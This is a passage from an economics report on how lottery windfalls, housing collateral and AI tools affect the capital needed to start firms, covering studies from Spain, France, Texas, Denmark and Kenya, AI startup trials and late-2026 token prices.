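Hurst and Lusardi looked for this pattern in American data and didn't find it. But some of the jump could be wealth management rather than new production, because the capital-heavy group includes finance, insurance and real estate, and someone who has just won more than a million dollars may set up a company simply to hold property or investments.

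### When windfalls led to stronger firms

The Spanish Christmas Lottery spreads its prizes over thousands of ordinary people, most of them in one province. About three-quarters of the population plays, and the prizes in a winning province average almost 6 percent of its annual output. In *How Do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?*, Bermejo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied the 50 Spanish provinces from 1994 to 2016.

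Each €1,000 of lottery prize money per resident added about 0.23 new firms for every 100 existing ones. The increase came in the year after the draw and then faded. But firms founded in winning provinces were larger, more profitable and longer-lived than firms founded elsewhere in the same year. Self-employment also rose, while existing firms didn't grow.

Bermejo and colleagues attribute these results mainly to easier financing. The effect was strongest in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, at 0.64 new firms per 100 compared with 0.12 in the industries that rely on it least. It was also clearer in provinces with less bank lending. However, the estimates for the comparison groups are so imprecise that these gaps could be due to chance. Winners' extra spending could also have helped new firms, although the effect was similar in industries that sell mostly outside the province.

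Cespedes, Huang and Parra (2023), in *More Money, More Options?*, found that American shopkeepers who received bonuses for selling jackpot-winning lottery tickets founded new firms that were larger, had high survival rates and tended to be outside retail. The owners who responded most to the bonuses were good at business and short of finance. All the shopkeepers already ran a business, so they had experience that a typical lottery winner lacks.

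According to Bermejo and colleagues, Andersen and Nielsen (2012) found that Danish businesses founded after an inheritance did worse than otherwise similar ones. This suggests that poor ideas had kept some heirs from starting firms before they inherited.

Government cash transfers have the same problem, since they reach people with and without good business ideas. *Simulation of Public Cash Transfer Programs on US Entrepreneurs’ Financing Constraint* (2024) models how American households respond to a temporary rise in income. In the model, whether the extra money leads more people to start firms depends on the ability of those who are close to starting one. The Mexican transfer experiment did raise entry into self-employment, but in trades that need little capital.

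### Who is short of money, and by how much

The people most likely to be constrained are those with little savings, especially if they have lost a job or are living through a recession. In Taiwan, the response was also larger among households that were unemployed, single or under 45. In Britain, Sauer and Wilson found that the overall link between wealth and starting a business came from single women. The American results are different. Golosov and colleagues found no larger response among low-income winners, and Hurst and Lusardi found no link between wealth and entry among young or female households. Some of the difference may come from using income to identify constrained people, because a person with a good salary can still have no savings.

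Lack of money appears to keep only a small number of people from starting firms. Dividing the money handed out by the number of extra owners it produced is one way to see this. All four figures are rough, and the Spanish one assumes an average of about 900,000 residents per province.

| Study | Recipients | What increased | Windfall per extra owner or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golosov and colleagues, United States | Lottery winners with jobs | Self-employment earning up to $15,000 | $21 million |
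| d'Astous and colleagues, Canada | Lottery winners under 55 | Owners of incorporated firms | $7 million |
| Huang and colleagues, Taiwan | Winners of more than $50,000 | Business owners | $58 million |
| Bermejo and colleagues, Spain | Residents of winning provinces | New firms | €15 million |

These sums are so large because most recipients didn't want to start a firm, however little it cost. The Taiwanese figure is the highest partly because the average big prize was worth about $880,000, far more than most businesses need. Unlike a lottery prize, a fall in startup costs benefits only people who want to start a firm.

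If AI cuts the cost of starting a one-person business by $20,000, and the saving has the same effect as $20,000 of winnings, the American estimate suggests that about one more worker in every thousand would become self-employed. That is an increase of around 3 percent, and most of the new businesses would earn very little. The true effect could well be larger, because a lower cost also makes the business more profitable and, unlike winnings, doesn't lead people to work less.

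There is less evidence on firms that grow, and it is more mixed. Windfalls led to larger, longer-lived firms in Spain and among American shopkeepers, but they did not increase growth in the incorporated firms of younger Canadian lottery winners. Nearly all of these businesses cost far less to start than a firm that trains its own AI models. Only the largest Taiwanese prizes reached $1 million, the low end of a typical seed round.

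## Credit and collateral: do people who can borrow more start more firms?

Borrowing can help show whether would-be founders lack cash or fear failure, since a borrower still owes the loan if the business fails. Most research on credit and new firms looks at houses, which are many people's most valuable asset and which lenders readily accept as collateral.

Suppose a house is worth $250,000, its owner owes $190,000 on the mortgage, and lenders let owners borrow up to 80 percent of a house's value in total, here $200,000. The owner can borrow another $10,000. If the price rises by 20 percent, to $300,000, the limit rises to $240,000 and the owner can borrow $50,000 instead of $10,000, enough to open most small businesses. A neighbour with an identical house and no mortgage could already borrow $200,000, so the price rise probably does not affect whether that neighbour starts a firm.

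Rising house prices also lead to more new firms for reasons unrelated to borrowing. A housing boom creates work for builders and estate agents, and homeowners who feel richer spend more in local shops. Researchers therefore need to separate the effect of collateral from these other effects.

### Separating collateral from a housing boom

*Housing Collateral and Entrepreneurship* (Schmalz, Sraer and Thesmar, 2017) compares French homeowners with renters in the same region, who live through the same housing boom but gain less borrowing power from it. Using the French labour force survey, which follows households for three years, the paper tests whether the gap in business creation between the two groups is wider where house prices have risen more. Owners' chance of starting a business, relative to renters, was 11 percent higher in a region at the 75th percentile of past price growth than in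 one at the 25th.

Rising prices also make owners richer, and richer people may start firms because they like being their own boss, even if they can't borrow more. In France, homeowners with a mortgage can almost never take out a second loan on the house, so a price rise makes them richer without making it easier to borrow. These owners were not significantly more likely than renters to start a business when prices rose. Among people who owned their homes outright, the increase was 28 percent. Outright owners are usually older and could respond to a boom differently for that reason, but greater wealth alone can't explain the result.

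Homeowners with a mortgage in the United States can usually borrow more as prices rise, so the same check isn't available there. *House Prices, Collateral and Self-Employment* (Adelino, Schoar and Severino, 2013) instead compares small workplaces with large ones, because a loan on a house can pay for a workplace with three staff but not one with a hundred. It also uses only the price growth predicted by how hard it is to build in an area. Where steep land or strict zoning limits construction, extra demand for housing mostly pushes up prices.

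A study of about 775 counties from 2002 to 2007 found that one extra percentage point of house-price growth raised employment growth in workplaces with one to four staff by 0.19 percentage points, relative to those with 50 or more. The effect on workplaces with more than ten staff was not distinguishable from the effect on the largest. The pattern also appeared among manufacturers in industries that ship goods long distances, whose sales depend little on local spending.

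The effect was stronger in industries where firms start with less money. Hurst and Lusardi had expected wealth to matter most where starting a firm is expensive, but Adelino and colleagues expected home loans to matter most where it is cheaper, because borrowing against a house rarely raises enough to start an expensive firm. Even their cheaper industries had an average startup cost of $132,000, and they cite research that put the average home equity line of credit during the boom at $2,623. Loans of that size could have enabled only very small businesses, or founders who already had most of the money.

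### How much entry depends on collateral

In a 2013 draft, Adelino, Schoar and Severino roughly estimated that collateral accounted for 10 to 25 percent of the rise in employment before the 2008 financial crisis, compared with about 40 percent for extra local demand. The published version, *House prices, collateral, and self-employment* (2015), attributes 15 to 25 percent of employment variation to collateral.

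These figures may be too high. They measure job growth in small workplaces relative to large ones, so they overstate the jobs added if large workplaces did worse where prices rose. Total payroll employment grew no faster in counties with bigger price rises. Unemployment did fall there, and Adelino and colleagues suggest that some job seekers moved into self-employment, which payroll figures don't count.

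*House Prices, Home Equity and Entrepreneurship* (Kerr, Kerr and Nanda, 2015) used a change in Texas law and found that collateral played a much smaller role in the creation of employer firms. Until 1998, the state's constitution prevented homeowners from borrowing against their houses except to buy or improve them. Texas then allowed loans for other purposes, as long as total borrowing against the house stayed within 80 percent of its value, and it allowed home equity lines of credit in 2003.

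Kerr and colleagues compared Texas with six nearby states from 1992 to 2007. Across the region, a 10 percent rise in house prices was associated with an entry rate about 0.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 8.8 percent. After the reform, the same price rise added only about 0.01 points more in Texas than elsewhere, which was 3 to 8 percent of the overall link between prices and entry, depending on the method.

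Home loans contributed little to most of the other firms that opened as prices rose. Between 2003 and 2007, 65 percent of these firms were in construction and real estate, and 82 percent began with one or two employees. None of the increase came from firms that lasted five years. The extra firms in Texas were spread across more industries and appeared to last longer, although the estimate for long-lived firms alone was not statistically significant.

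To find out who was short of collateral, Kerr and colleagues also followed 529,600 homeowners in 15 states who had jobs in 2000. About 85 percent had moved in before 1998 and already had home equity averaging $117,000. After adjusting for wealth, earnings and other differences, they found that rising prices made these longer-term owners no more likely to found an employer firm by 2004 than owners who could not borrow more.

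The people who did respond had moved in more recently, had little equity, and then gained more than $75,000 as prices rose. They made up 3 to 6 percent of the sample. Their entry rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher, half the average rate of 1.6 percent. Spread over all homeowners, their response raised entry by 2.8 percent, compared with about 36 percent in the unadjusted figures.

Many founders who borrow against their houses could have started without the loan. In a 2007 Census survey, 12 percent of new employer firms had used home equity. But Kerr and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in a state's house prices raised this share by only 0.3 percentage points, and that the loans partly replaced money from friends and family. Founders may choose home equity loans for their low interest rates.

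### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Adelino and colleagues measured jobs in small workplaces, including older ones that a loan may have kept open, while Kerr and colleagues counted new employer firms. The French study includes everyone who registered a new business, with or without staff. The percentages also cover different groups. Among Kerr and colleagues' homeowners, a 50 percent increase for a small group is a 2.8 percent increase across all of them.

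It is harder to explain why the Americans who responded to extra collateral had little home equity, while the French people who responded owned their homes outright. French banks may have wanted more security for a business loan, or French founders may have had fewer alternatives, such as credit cards. The French effect was larger among poorer homeowners, which fits either explanation. In both countries, at least, extra collateral did nothing for people who couldn't borrow against it.

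A mortgage reform in Denmark gave homeowners more access to credit without making them richer, which allows a test that doesn't rely on house prices. In one draft of *Wealth Effects Versus Credit Constraints As Drivers of Entrepreneurship*, Jensen, Leth-Petersen and Nanda reported that the owners who benefited were no more likely than others to start firms, and that their firms were no larger at the start and no more likely to survive.

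*Housing Collateral, Credit Constraints and Entrepreneurship*, a 2014 draft by the same team (Nanda, Jensen and Leth-Petersen), reported that more firms opened but more also soon closed, so the number of entrepreneurs did not rise for long. Both results came from studying the same reform, so the effect was probably small enough to depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Who the extra founders are

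Nanda and colleagues suggested in that draft that the extra founders may have been starting worse businesses than those already operating. Andersen and Nielsen tested a similar idea with Danish inheritances in *Ability or Finances as Constraints on Entrepreneurship*. They matched 304 people who started a business after a relative's sudden death left them unexpected money with similar people who started one at the same time without a windfall. The heirs' firms were less likely to survive and made lower profits. According to a 2014 summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), the gap lasted up to five years after the firms opened, and the heirs' total personal income was also lower.

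Andersen and Nielsen concluded that the typical person kept from starting a firm by a lack of money is a weak entrepreneur. If so, banks were often right to refuse such people loans, and giving them money creates firms that soon close.

But the extra founders can be less able than average and still be right to start a firm. In the earlier worked example, a founder gives up a $30,000 job, pays $10,000 to set up, and can raise 1.5 times their own wealth. Starting the firm beats keeping the job only for people with an ability (θ) above about 658 if they have $10,000 of wealth, or above about 425 if they have $30,000. So a $20,000 inheritance that takes people from $10,000 to $30,000 brings in founders with abilities between 425 and 658, who are less able than those who would have started anyway. Yet a founder with an ability of 500 now earns about $44,000 from the business, $14,000 more than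 the job pays. Someone who compared only average profits could wrongly conclude that this founder should have kept the job.

Extra founders may also do badly because they start too small. An inheritance can be enough to open a shop but not enough to stock it properly or survive a slow first year. If that is the problem, more money should make their firms more profitable, whereas it would do little for less able founders.

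The French data give some support to the view that founders start too small. Schmalz and colleagues followed firms registered in 1998. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of earlier house-price growth increased the total assets of homeowners' firms by 13 percent relative to renters' firms. The homeowners' firms also had more debt, and they were still larger in 2006, the last year of the data. They were no less productive for the capital and labour they used, and they produced more per worker. If easier credit had mainly let in weak founders, productivity should have fallen.

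Jensen, Leth-Petersen and Nanda took a more favourable view of the extra founders in a later version of their study of the Danish reform, *Financing Constraints, Home Equity and Selection into Entrepreneurship* (2021). They found that these people often entered industries where they had never worked, but had earned more before starting their firms. A significant share of the firms were long-lived. Lenders may have turned these founders down because they had no record in the industry, even though they were capable.

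The source of the money may also help explain why the extra firms in Texas seemed to last while the Danish heirs' firms did not. An heir can spend an inheritance on a business without convincing anyone else that it will work. Someone who borrows against a house has to satisfy a lender about the loan, though not necessarily about the business plan, and could lose the house.

### If AI lowers the capital requirement

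For a founder who can't raise enough money, AI tools that make a firm cheaper to start have much the same effect as a larger loan. The American evidence therefore suggests that they would increase entry substantially among a small group and little among everyone else. If 5 percent of people are short of capital and their entry rate rises by half, total entry rises by only 2.5 percent. This estimate could be too low, because Kerr and colleagues studied homeowners. About 30 percent of the people in their data rented, and a larger share of renters may be short of capital because they have no house to borrow against. Collateral studies can't measure how renters would respond to lower startup costs. They also cover mostly one-person businesses and small employers, not companies that train large AI models.

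The average quality of new firms could fall even if every founder chooses sensibly. In the worked example, cutting the setup cost from $10,000 to $2,000 lowers the ability cutoff from about 658 to 408 for someone with $10,000 of wealth, but only from 425 to 376 for someone with plenty of money. More of the new founders would be less able, and most of those would have little wealth.

A founder who needs to pay for only a few subscriptions can start a firm without a bank's approval. If firms became cheaper to start, new founders would therefore include some people whom a bank would have been right to refuse, and others whom it would have refused only because they were new to the industry.

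## How AI replaces work that founders used to pay for

The collateral studies suggest that lower startup costs help a founder in much the same way as a bigger loan. How much AI lowers those costs depends on how much of a firm's startup capital pays for skilled office work, such as coding, design, marketing, bookkeeping, legal drafting and customer support.

### What AI does, and who checks it

Software development has changed the most. AI is becoming the main way to write software, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, and several leading engineers now say it writes better code than they do. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes a founder who produced in a few hours what an outside development team had previously charged $1,000 for. A founder can test an app by clicking through it, but that won't reveal a security hole or a fault that appears only with a thousand users. A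 firm that stores payment details or medical records still needs an engineer to review the code.

Founders can judge most design and marketing work by looking at it. AI tools produce logos, page layouts, adverts and emails in minutes, and a bad draft does little harm because the founder can ask for another. Manufacturing drawings are riskier because a mistake can ruin a batch of goods.

In bookkeeping, AI can sort transactions, match payments to invoices and write to customers who pay late. Nielsen describes FazeShift, a startup that automates this work. Clerks usually copy data between spreadsheets, accounting software and banking sites. FazeShift's AI handles the whole process and flags cases for people to resolve. Comparing the books with the bank balance is a useful check, but it won't reveal a personal purchase recorded as a business expense, and the owner is responsible to the tax authority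 for that mistake.

Legal drafts are harder to check. AI can write a contract, a privacy policy or terms of sale, but a founder without legal training may not notice an error in a contract until there is a dispute. The sensible way to save money is to pay a lawyer for an hour of review instead of several hours of drafting.

In customer support, the customer sees a mistake before the founder does. Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how likely they would be to hand support to people, to AI, or to people working with AI. The average likelihood was 74 percent for people working with AI, 42 percent for people alone and 39 percent for AI alone, according to Buteau's summary in *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*.

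AI scores very differently on tests of paid work depending on the size of the job. GDPval uses professional tasks that usually take an expert a few hours. Nielsen reports that in December 2025, human judges preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to the expert's on 60 percent of these tasks and preferred the expert's on 26 percent. The Remote Labor Index uses larger jobs, drawn from 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, including web apps, graphic design, video and data analysis. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, a data company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

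The best AI agent matched the freelancer's work on only 2.5 percent of those projects when the index came out in October 2025. Eight months later the figure was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Progress that fast soon makes any score out of date. The index measures agents working without help, though, and founders don't have to use them that way. A freelance marketplace, Upwork, found that adding a human expert raised agents' completion rates by up to 70 percent, as Yanakiev (2026) reports in *Can AI agents replace freelancers?*

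Whether an unreliable AI tool saves a founder money depends partly on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a freelancer would do a job for $200, an AI attempt costs $5, and checking the result takes an hour that the founder values at $40. If the attempt fails, the founder hires the freelancer after all. The expected cost is $45 plus $200 times the chance of failure, so trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 22.5 percent of the time. At a success rate of 16 percent, the average cost is $213, slightly more than the freelancer's fee. At 50 percent it is $145, and at 90 percent it is $65. This assumes that the founder can recognise a failure, which is easier with a logo than with a contract.

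### When a hire pays for itself

A small firm needs a little of many skills, but it usually has to hire a whole employee to get one of them. Suppose a firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of what it sells. It needs $10,000 of monthly revenue to cover a marketing specialist who costs $6,000 a month, but only about $330 to cover a tool that costs $200 a month. The revenue needed is the monthly cost divided by the margin, here 60%.

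Below $10,000 a month, the firm has to lose money on the specialist or do without. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that AI lowers a business's minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which its costs per unit are low enough for it to compete. According to *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026), AI does this by letting a handful of people do jobs that each used to need a specialist, from accounting to customer service.

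But the founder of a very small firm would rarely have hired the specialist. Freelancers have long sold skills by the hour, so the tool should be compared with them too. The table is for a hypothetical firm that has $4,000 of other monthly costs. The money it keeps from sales starts at zero and grows by $1,000 a month.

| Source of marketing help | Monthly cost | Monthly revenue needed to cover it | Total shortfall before the firm breaks even |
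|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialist | $6,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| Freelancer, 40 hours at $60 | $2,400 | $4,000 | $23,800 |
| Freelancer, 10 hours at $60 | $600 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| AI tool | $200 | $333 | $11,000 |

The tool saves $44,000 of startup capital compared with the specialist, but only $2,000 compared with ten hours of freelance help. Freelancers can also charge much less than $60 an hour. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, or about $17 an hour at the median project length. Ten hours at that rate would cost less than the tool.

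AI probably cuts the price of a small, well-defined job by less than its advocates suggest. It makes a bigger difference when a founder needs many versions or doesn't yet know what to ask for. With a freelancer, the founder has to write a brief, get a quote, wait for the work and pay more for each change. Ryz Labs, another company in Nielsen's account, gives one product description to several AI coding tools at once and builds the idea three ways. It then shows users the best version and rebuilds features during the call. If freelancers charged $1,000 a version, three prototypes would cost $3,000, and a founder with little money could build only one.

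### A trial with 515 startups

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested what happens when founders learn where in their firms to use AI. They studied 515 startups in a virtual accelerator, a short training and mentoring programme run by the business school INSEAD. Half of the startups had teams of four or fewer, more than half already had a product and customers, and about a third had revenue. The trial therefore covers young, ambitious firms that had already started.

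A computer assigned 255 startups to the treatment group and 260 to the control group. Both groups had access to leading AI models, about $25,000 in credits and partner tools, and three hours of technical training a week. Their weekly one-hour workshops differed. The control group studied standard startup practice, such as how to define a target customer and test an idea, while the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, including FazeShift and Ryz Labs.

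The treated startups found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44 percent more than the control group's 6.1. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. Treated startups also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the control group's revenue.

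Founders of the treated startups also said they needed 39.5 percent less outside capital than the control group did, a gap that Clark puts at just over $220,000. That implies average demand of roughly $560,000 in the control group and $340,000 in the treated group. Demand for labour was the same in both groups.

Because everyone had AI, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it, not the difference between firms that use it and firms that don't. AI's total effect on costs could be larger than 39.5 percent, since the control group was already saving money with it in about six ways. The result also means cheap tools alone don't remove the barrier. A founder without much money may also lack contacts who would show them what the tools can do.

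The capital figure is weaker evidence than the revenue figure because it measures what founders expected to need, not what they raised or spent. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan the researchers registered as the programme began, defines capital demand as investment expectations and labour demand as the job postings founders expected to make, and lists both as secondary outcomes. The programme lasted about ten weeks, too short to show whether the founders later had to ask for more capital.

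The workshops may also have changed how much money founders thought they should ask for. One of the case studies was Ranger, a software-testing company that used AI to improve its margins and put off raising money. Founders who had just heard that story might well ask for less even if their costs hadn't changed.

It is also odd that capital demand fell so much while hiring plans stayed the same, since pay is usually a young software company's largest expense. Treated founders may have planned to pay new staff out of their higher revenue, in which case they needed less outside money because they were selling more, not because the firm was cheaper to run. The gains in revenue and investment were both largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the most successful treated startups didn't avoid investors.

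The results also exclude the cost of mistakes. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* points out that the trial counted tasks without measuring their quality or error rates. The uses founders reported included replacing a part-time designer with AI and using an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials. An error in a medical trial plan could cost far more than the specialist would have, and it might not surface within ten weeks.

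The registered plan includes checking whether the startups are still operating six months after the programme. That should be better evidence than founders' expectations about whether the treated firms needed less money.

### Gains that depend on the owner

In an earlier trial, the value of AI depended on who used it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group of them a GPT-4 business assistant. The entrepreneurs already ran small businesses and were not founding new firms.

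The trial ran for five months and found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. However, the version in a management journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

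An AI assistant might suggest both a price cut and a new product line, and the owner has to judge which suits the shop. An owner with poor judgment can lose money faster by acting on a steady supply of plausible ideas. If AI mainly helps people who already run businesses well, it will do less for inexperienced founders than one might expect from the price of a subscription.

The accelerator trial did not find the same split. According to Nielsen, founders without technical training gained too, and the gains were not concentrated among startups that were ahead at the outset. The gain in paying customers was somewhat larger among startups that had none to begin with. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4 did, and the workshops gave founders worked examples to copy, while the Kenyan owners had to choose among suggestions on their own. But an accelerator selects its members, and few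 of its founders would resemble the struggling Kenyan shopkeepers, so the trial can't show whether the weakest owners now gain from AI.

Founders report very different gains from AI. Colaiacovo and Koning's survey asked founders how many more employees they would need to produce the same output without it. The average answer was 55 percent, but the median was 17 percent, and about 30 percent of founders said they would need no more employees. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's routines gave an average of 91 percent, compared with 24 percent where staff used it informally. These estimates are guesses about a hypothetical situation, and founders who reorganised their firms around AI may overestimate its benefits because they want to believe the effort was worthwhile.

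### Do smaller teams need less money?

*Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company Gusto, which don't depend on founders' guesses, to compare American firms founded in 2023 with firms founded in 2024. In information industries and professional services, which include software companies, law firms and accountants, the 2024 firms had about 6 percent fewer employees after a year. The gap was about 16 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and averaged around 10 percent in other technology hubs. The size of new firms did not meaningfully change outside these hubs or in other industries.

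For a firm that would have had five employees, 6 percent is less than a third of one job. At $6,000 a month per person, that saves about $1,800 a month, which is useful but much less than a specialist's full pay.

AI could explain the pattern, since the gap appears in the places and industries that adopted it first. A slump in technology hiring could too. Bowen argues that falling interest rates should have led the 2024 firms to hire more, but rates began to fall only late that year. The mix of firms may also have changed. If AI enabled more very small firms to open, the average would fall even if no firm hired fewer people than it otherwise would have. Gusto's records also leave out founders who never hired anyone, so they could miss some of the largest savings.

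German startups report a similar mix. In a survey described in *Jedes vierte Startup hat auf Neueinstellungen verzichtet* (2026), one in four had decided against new hires because of AI, while about one in six had taken on extra staff because of it. The average startup had 12 employees, down from 13 a year earlier. Gupta and co-authors find that growth at venture-backed companies depends less on payroll than it used to, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*.

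The difference in size is larger among firms that sell AI products. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups from Y Combinator, an American accelerator that invests in its members, and a wider set of venture-backed companies. AI-native firms, which build their business around AI from the start, had 25 percent fewer staff than other Y Combinator startups of the same industry and age. They had proportionally more engineers and fewer managers and entry-level workers. Investors nevertheless valued the two kinds of firm about equally. In the wider set the staffing gap was 12 percent, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

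Kim and Koning traced the gap to what the firms sold. Startups whose job postings named tools such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were no smaller once the comparison allowed for other differences. Those that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. For example, a company whose software makes presentations can serve more clients with the same staff, while one that designs them for clients needs more designers as it grows. This helps software founders, but it is little evidence of whether a dentist or a plumber can open with fewer employees by using a chatbot.

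Despite having fewer staff, the AI-native firms raised about as much money as the others, and roughly 20 percent more per employee, according to Buteau in *The rise of the AI-native firm*. Their higher proportion of engineers explains little of that difference. If engineers earn $180,000 a year and other staff $90,000, a team of ten with four engineers costs $1.26 million a year. A team 25 percent smaller, with 45 percent engineers, costs about $980,000, or 22 percent less.

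Some of the remaining money may pay for tokens, or for more time before the firm has to raise again. Investors may also have given AI firms more than they needed, because they expected fast growth or because AI was fashionable. The amount raised is therefore a poor measure of the capital requirement, and the study can't show whether an AI-native firm could have opened with less. The comparison also isn't randomized. People who found AI companies differ in other ways from people who don't, and some startups may use the AI-native label as marketing.

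Small teams may also produce lower-quality products. Kim and Kang's *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products. It finds that solo founders accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase in launches after ChatGPT's release, but that teams still dominated the top rankings.

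### What AI leaves on the bill

AI can reduce the capital a firm needs by no more than the share that pays for work AI can do. Suppose a café and a software firm each need $100,000, and AI cuts the cost of such work by 70 percent. If the café spends $10,000 on branding, a website, bookkeeping and legal drafts, it saves $7,000, while a software firm that spends $70,000 on development and similar work saves $49,000. The café's owner still needs $93,000 for the lease deposit, ovens, initial stock, and wages for cooks and servers.

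The law requires some of the remaining costs. AI can fill in an application for a food or alcohol licence, but the fee and the inspection don't change. A pharmacy needs a licensed pharmacist however good its software is. PYMNTS reports that Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, from his home with $20,000 and no employees, and that it reached $401 million in sales in its first full year. Someone still had to prescribe and dispense the drugs, so Medvi presumably bought that work from other firms. A single case also doesn't show how many founders spent $20,000 in the same way and failed.

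Finding customers also still costs money. In the accelerator trial, treated startups completed more internal tasks than the control group, such as building products and making financial models, but no more customer interviews or investor pitches. AI can write an advert, but the founder has to pay to show it, and that may cost more if the same tools let many rivals advertise too.

AI reduces the living costs a founder must cover before opening only if it saves enough time to bring the opening forward. Many solo founders never paid a designer or a bookkeeper and did the work themselves in the evenings, so for them an AI tool replaces unpaid hours and adds a subscription. A founder who needs $3,500 a month to live on, and who opens after four months instead of six, needs $7,000 less in savings. If the opening has to wait for a licence or a lease, finishing the website sooner doesn't reduce those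 living costs.

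## What it costs a new firm to use AI models

Many founders pay a flat monthly subscription for AI, as with the $200 tool in the marketing example. A firm that builds a model into its product, or runs agents for hours at a time, usually pays by the token. Its monthly bill can range from a few dollars to more than its payroll.

### Billing by the token

The AI developer Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Pricing* page. At those rates, the 10,000 monthly email exchanges in the earlier example would cost about $56, not counting standing instructions. The same exchanges would cost $1.40 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model.

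Agents use far more tokens than this. An agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, running software and deciding what to do next. Each step sends the whole conversation to the model again, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a task with 10 steps uses 110,000 input tokens, while one with 100 steps uses 10.1 million. At Opus 5.5's rate, the first costs 44 cents and the second about $40.

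Suppliers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to read it again. With Opus 5.5, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, and each later reading costs a twentieth of that rate. The 100-step task then costs about $3, plus the cost of its output. But the cheapest kind of storage expires after five minutes without use, so if an agent stops to wait for an employee's answer, the firm may have to pay to store everything again.

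In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents. That is a light hour's work, and a firm can run many agents at once. Claude Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Even at 58 cents an hour each, a thousand agents would cost $580 an hour. Mistakes can also be expensive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, caught an agent wasting that amount over one weekend.

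### Prices in late 2026

The table gives prices per million tokens. Its last column is the average price for a mix that *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham 2026) treats as typical of coding agents, with 20 input tokens for each output token and 95 percent of the input read from the cache. This average leaves out the charge for storing text. The price of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive general model, comes from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison 2026), and the price of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest, comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

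| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Coding-agent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.32 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), from its developer, Moonshot AI | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.66 |
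| Kimi K3 (open-weight), from the cheapest host | $0.28 | $0.13 | $9.60 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, other companies can run it and sell access, and Wickham lists 21 sellers. Sonnet 5.5 still costs less on this mix than Kimi K3 does from all but three of them. Opus 5.5 costs about 17 percent more than Kimi K3 does from Moonshot. Wickham found Opus slightly smarter but kept using Kimi K3 for its price. Prices per token are only a rough guide to cost, since one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job.

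A firm can also run an open-weight model itself. Wickham estimates that a server able to run Kimi K3 costs $550,000 and that the loan, space, power and network connection come to about $23,000 a month. At 75 percent of capacity, tokens would cost about $0.25 per million, less than a quarter of Moonshot's price, but at 1 percent they would cost more than $18 per million. Buying the server saves money only if a firm would otherwise spend more on Kimi K3 tokens than the $23,000 a month plus what it pays someone to maintain the machine. Renting the processors avoids the purchase but costs about the same each month. Nearly all new firms would therefore save money with open-weight models only if they bought access from a host.

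Few firms use open models. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that only 6.4 percent of its customers that buy AI use platforms offering open models. Those platforms also sell closed models, so the share using open models is probably lower.

### Cheaper models and bigger bills

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch in March 2023, according to *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026). Tunguz, a venture investor, writes that token prices have fallen tenfold every year for three years, but the supporting figures, from $30 to under $3, show a tenfold fall over the whole period. The fall is steeper if GPT-4 is compared with Haiku 5.5, which is almost certainly more capable and costs $0.10 for the same amount of input. That is a 300-fold fall in under four years, or nearly fivefold a year.

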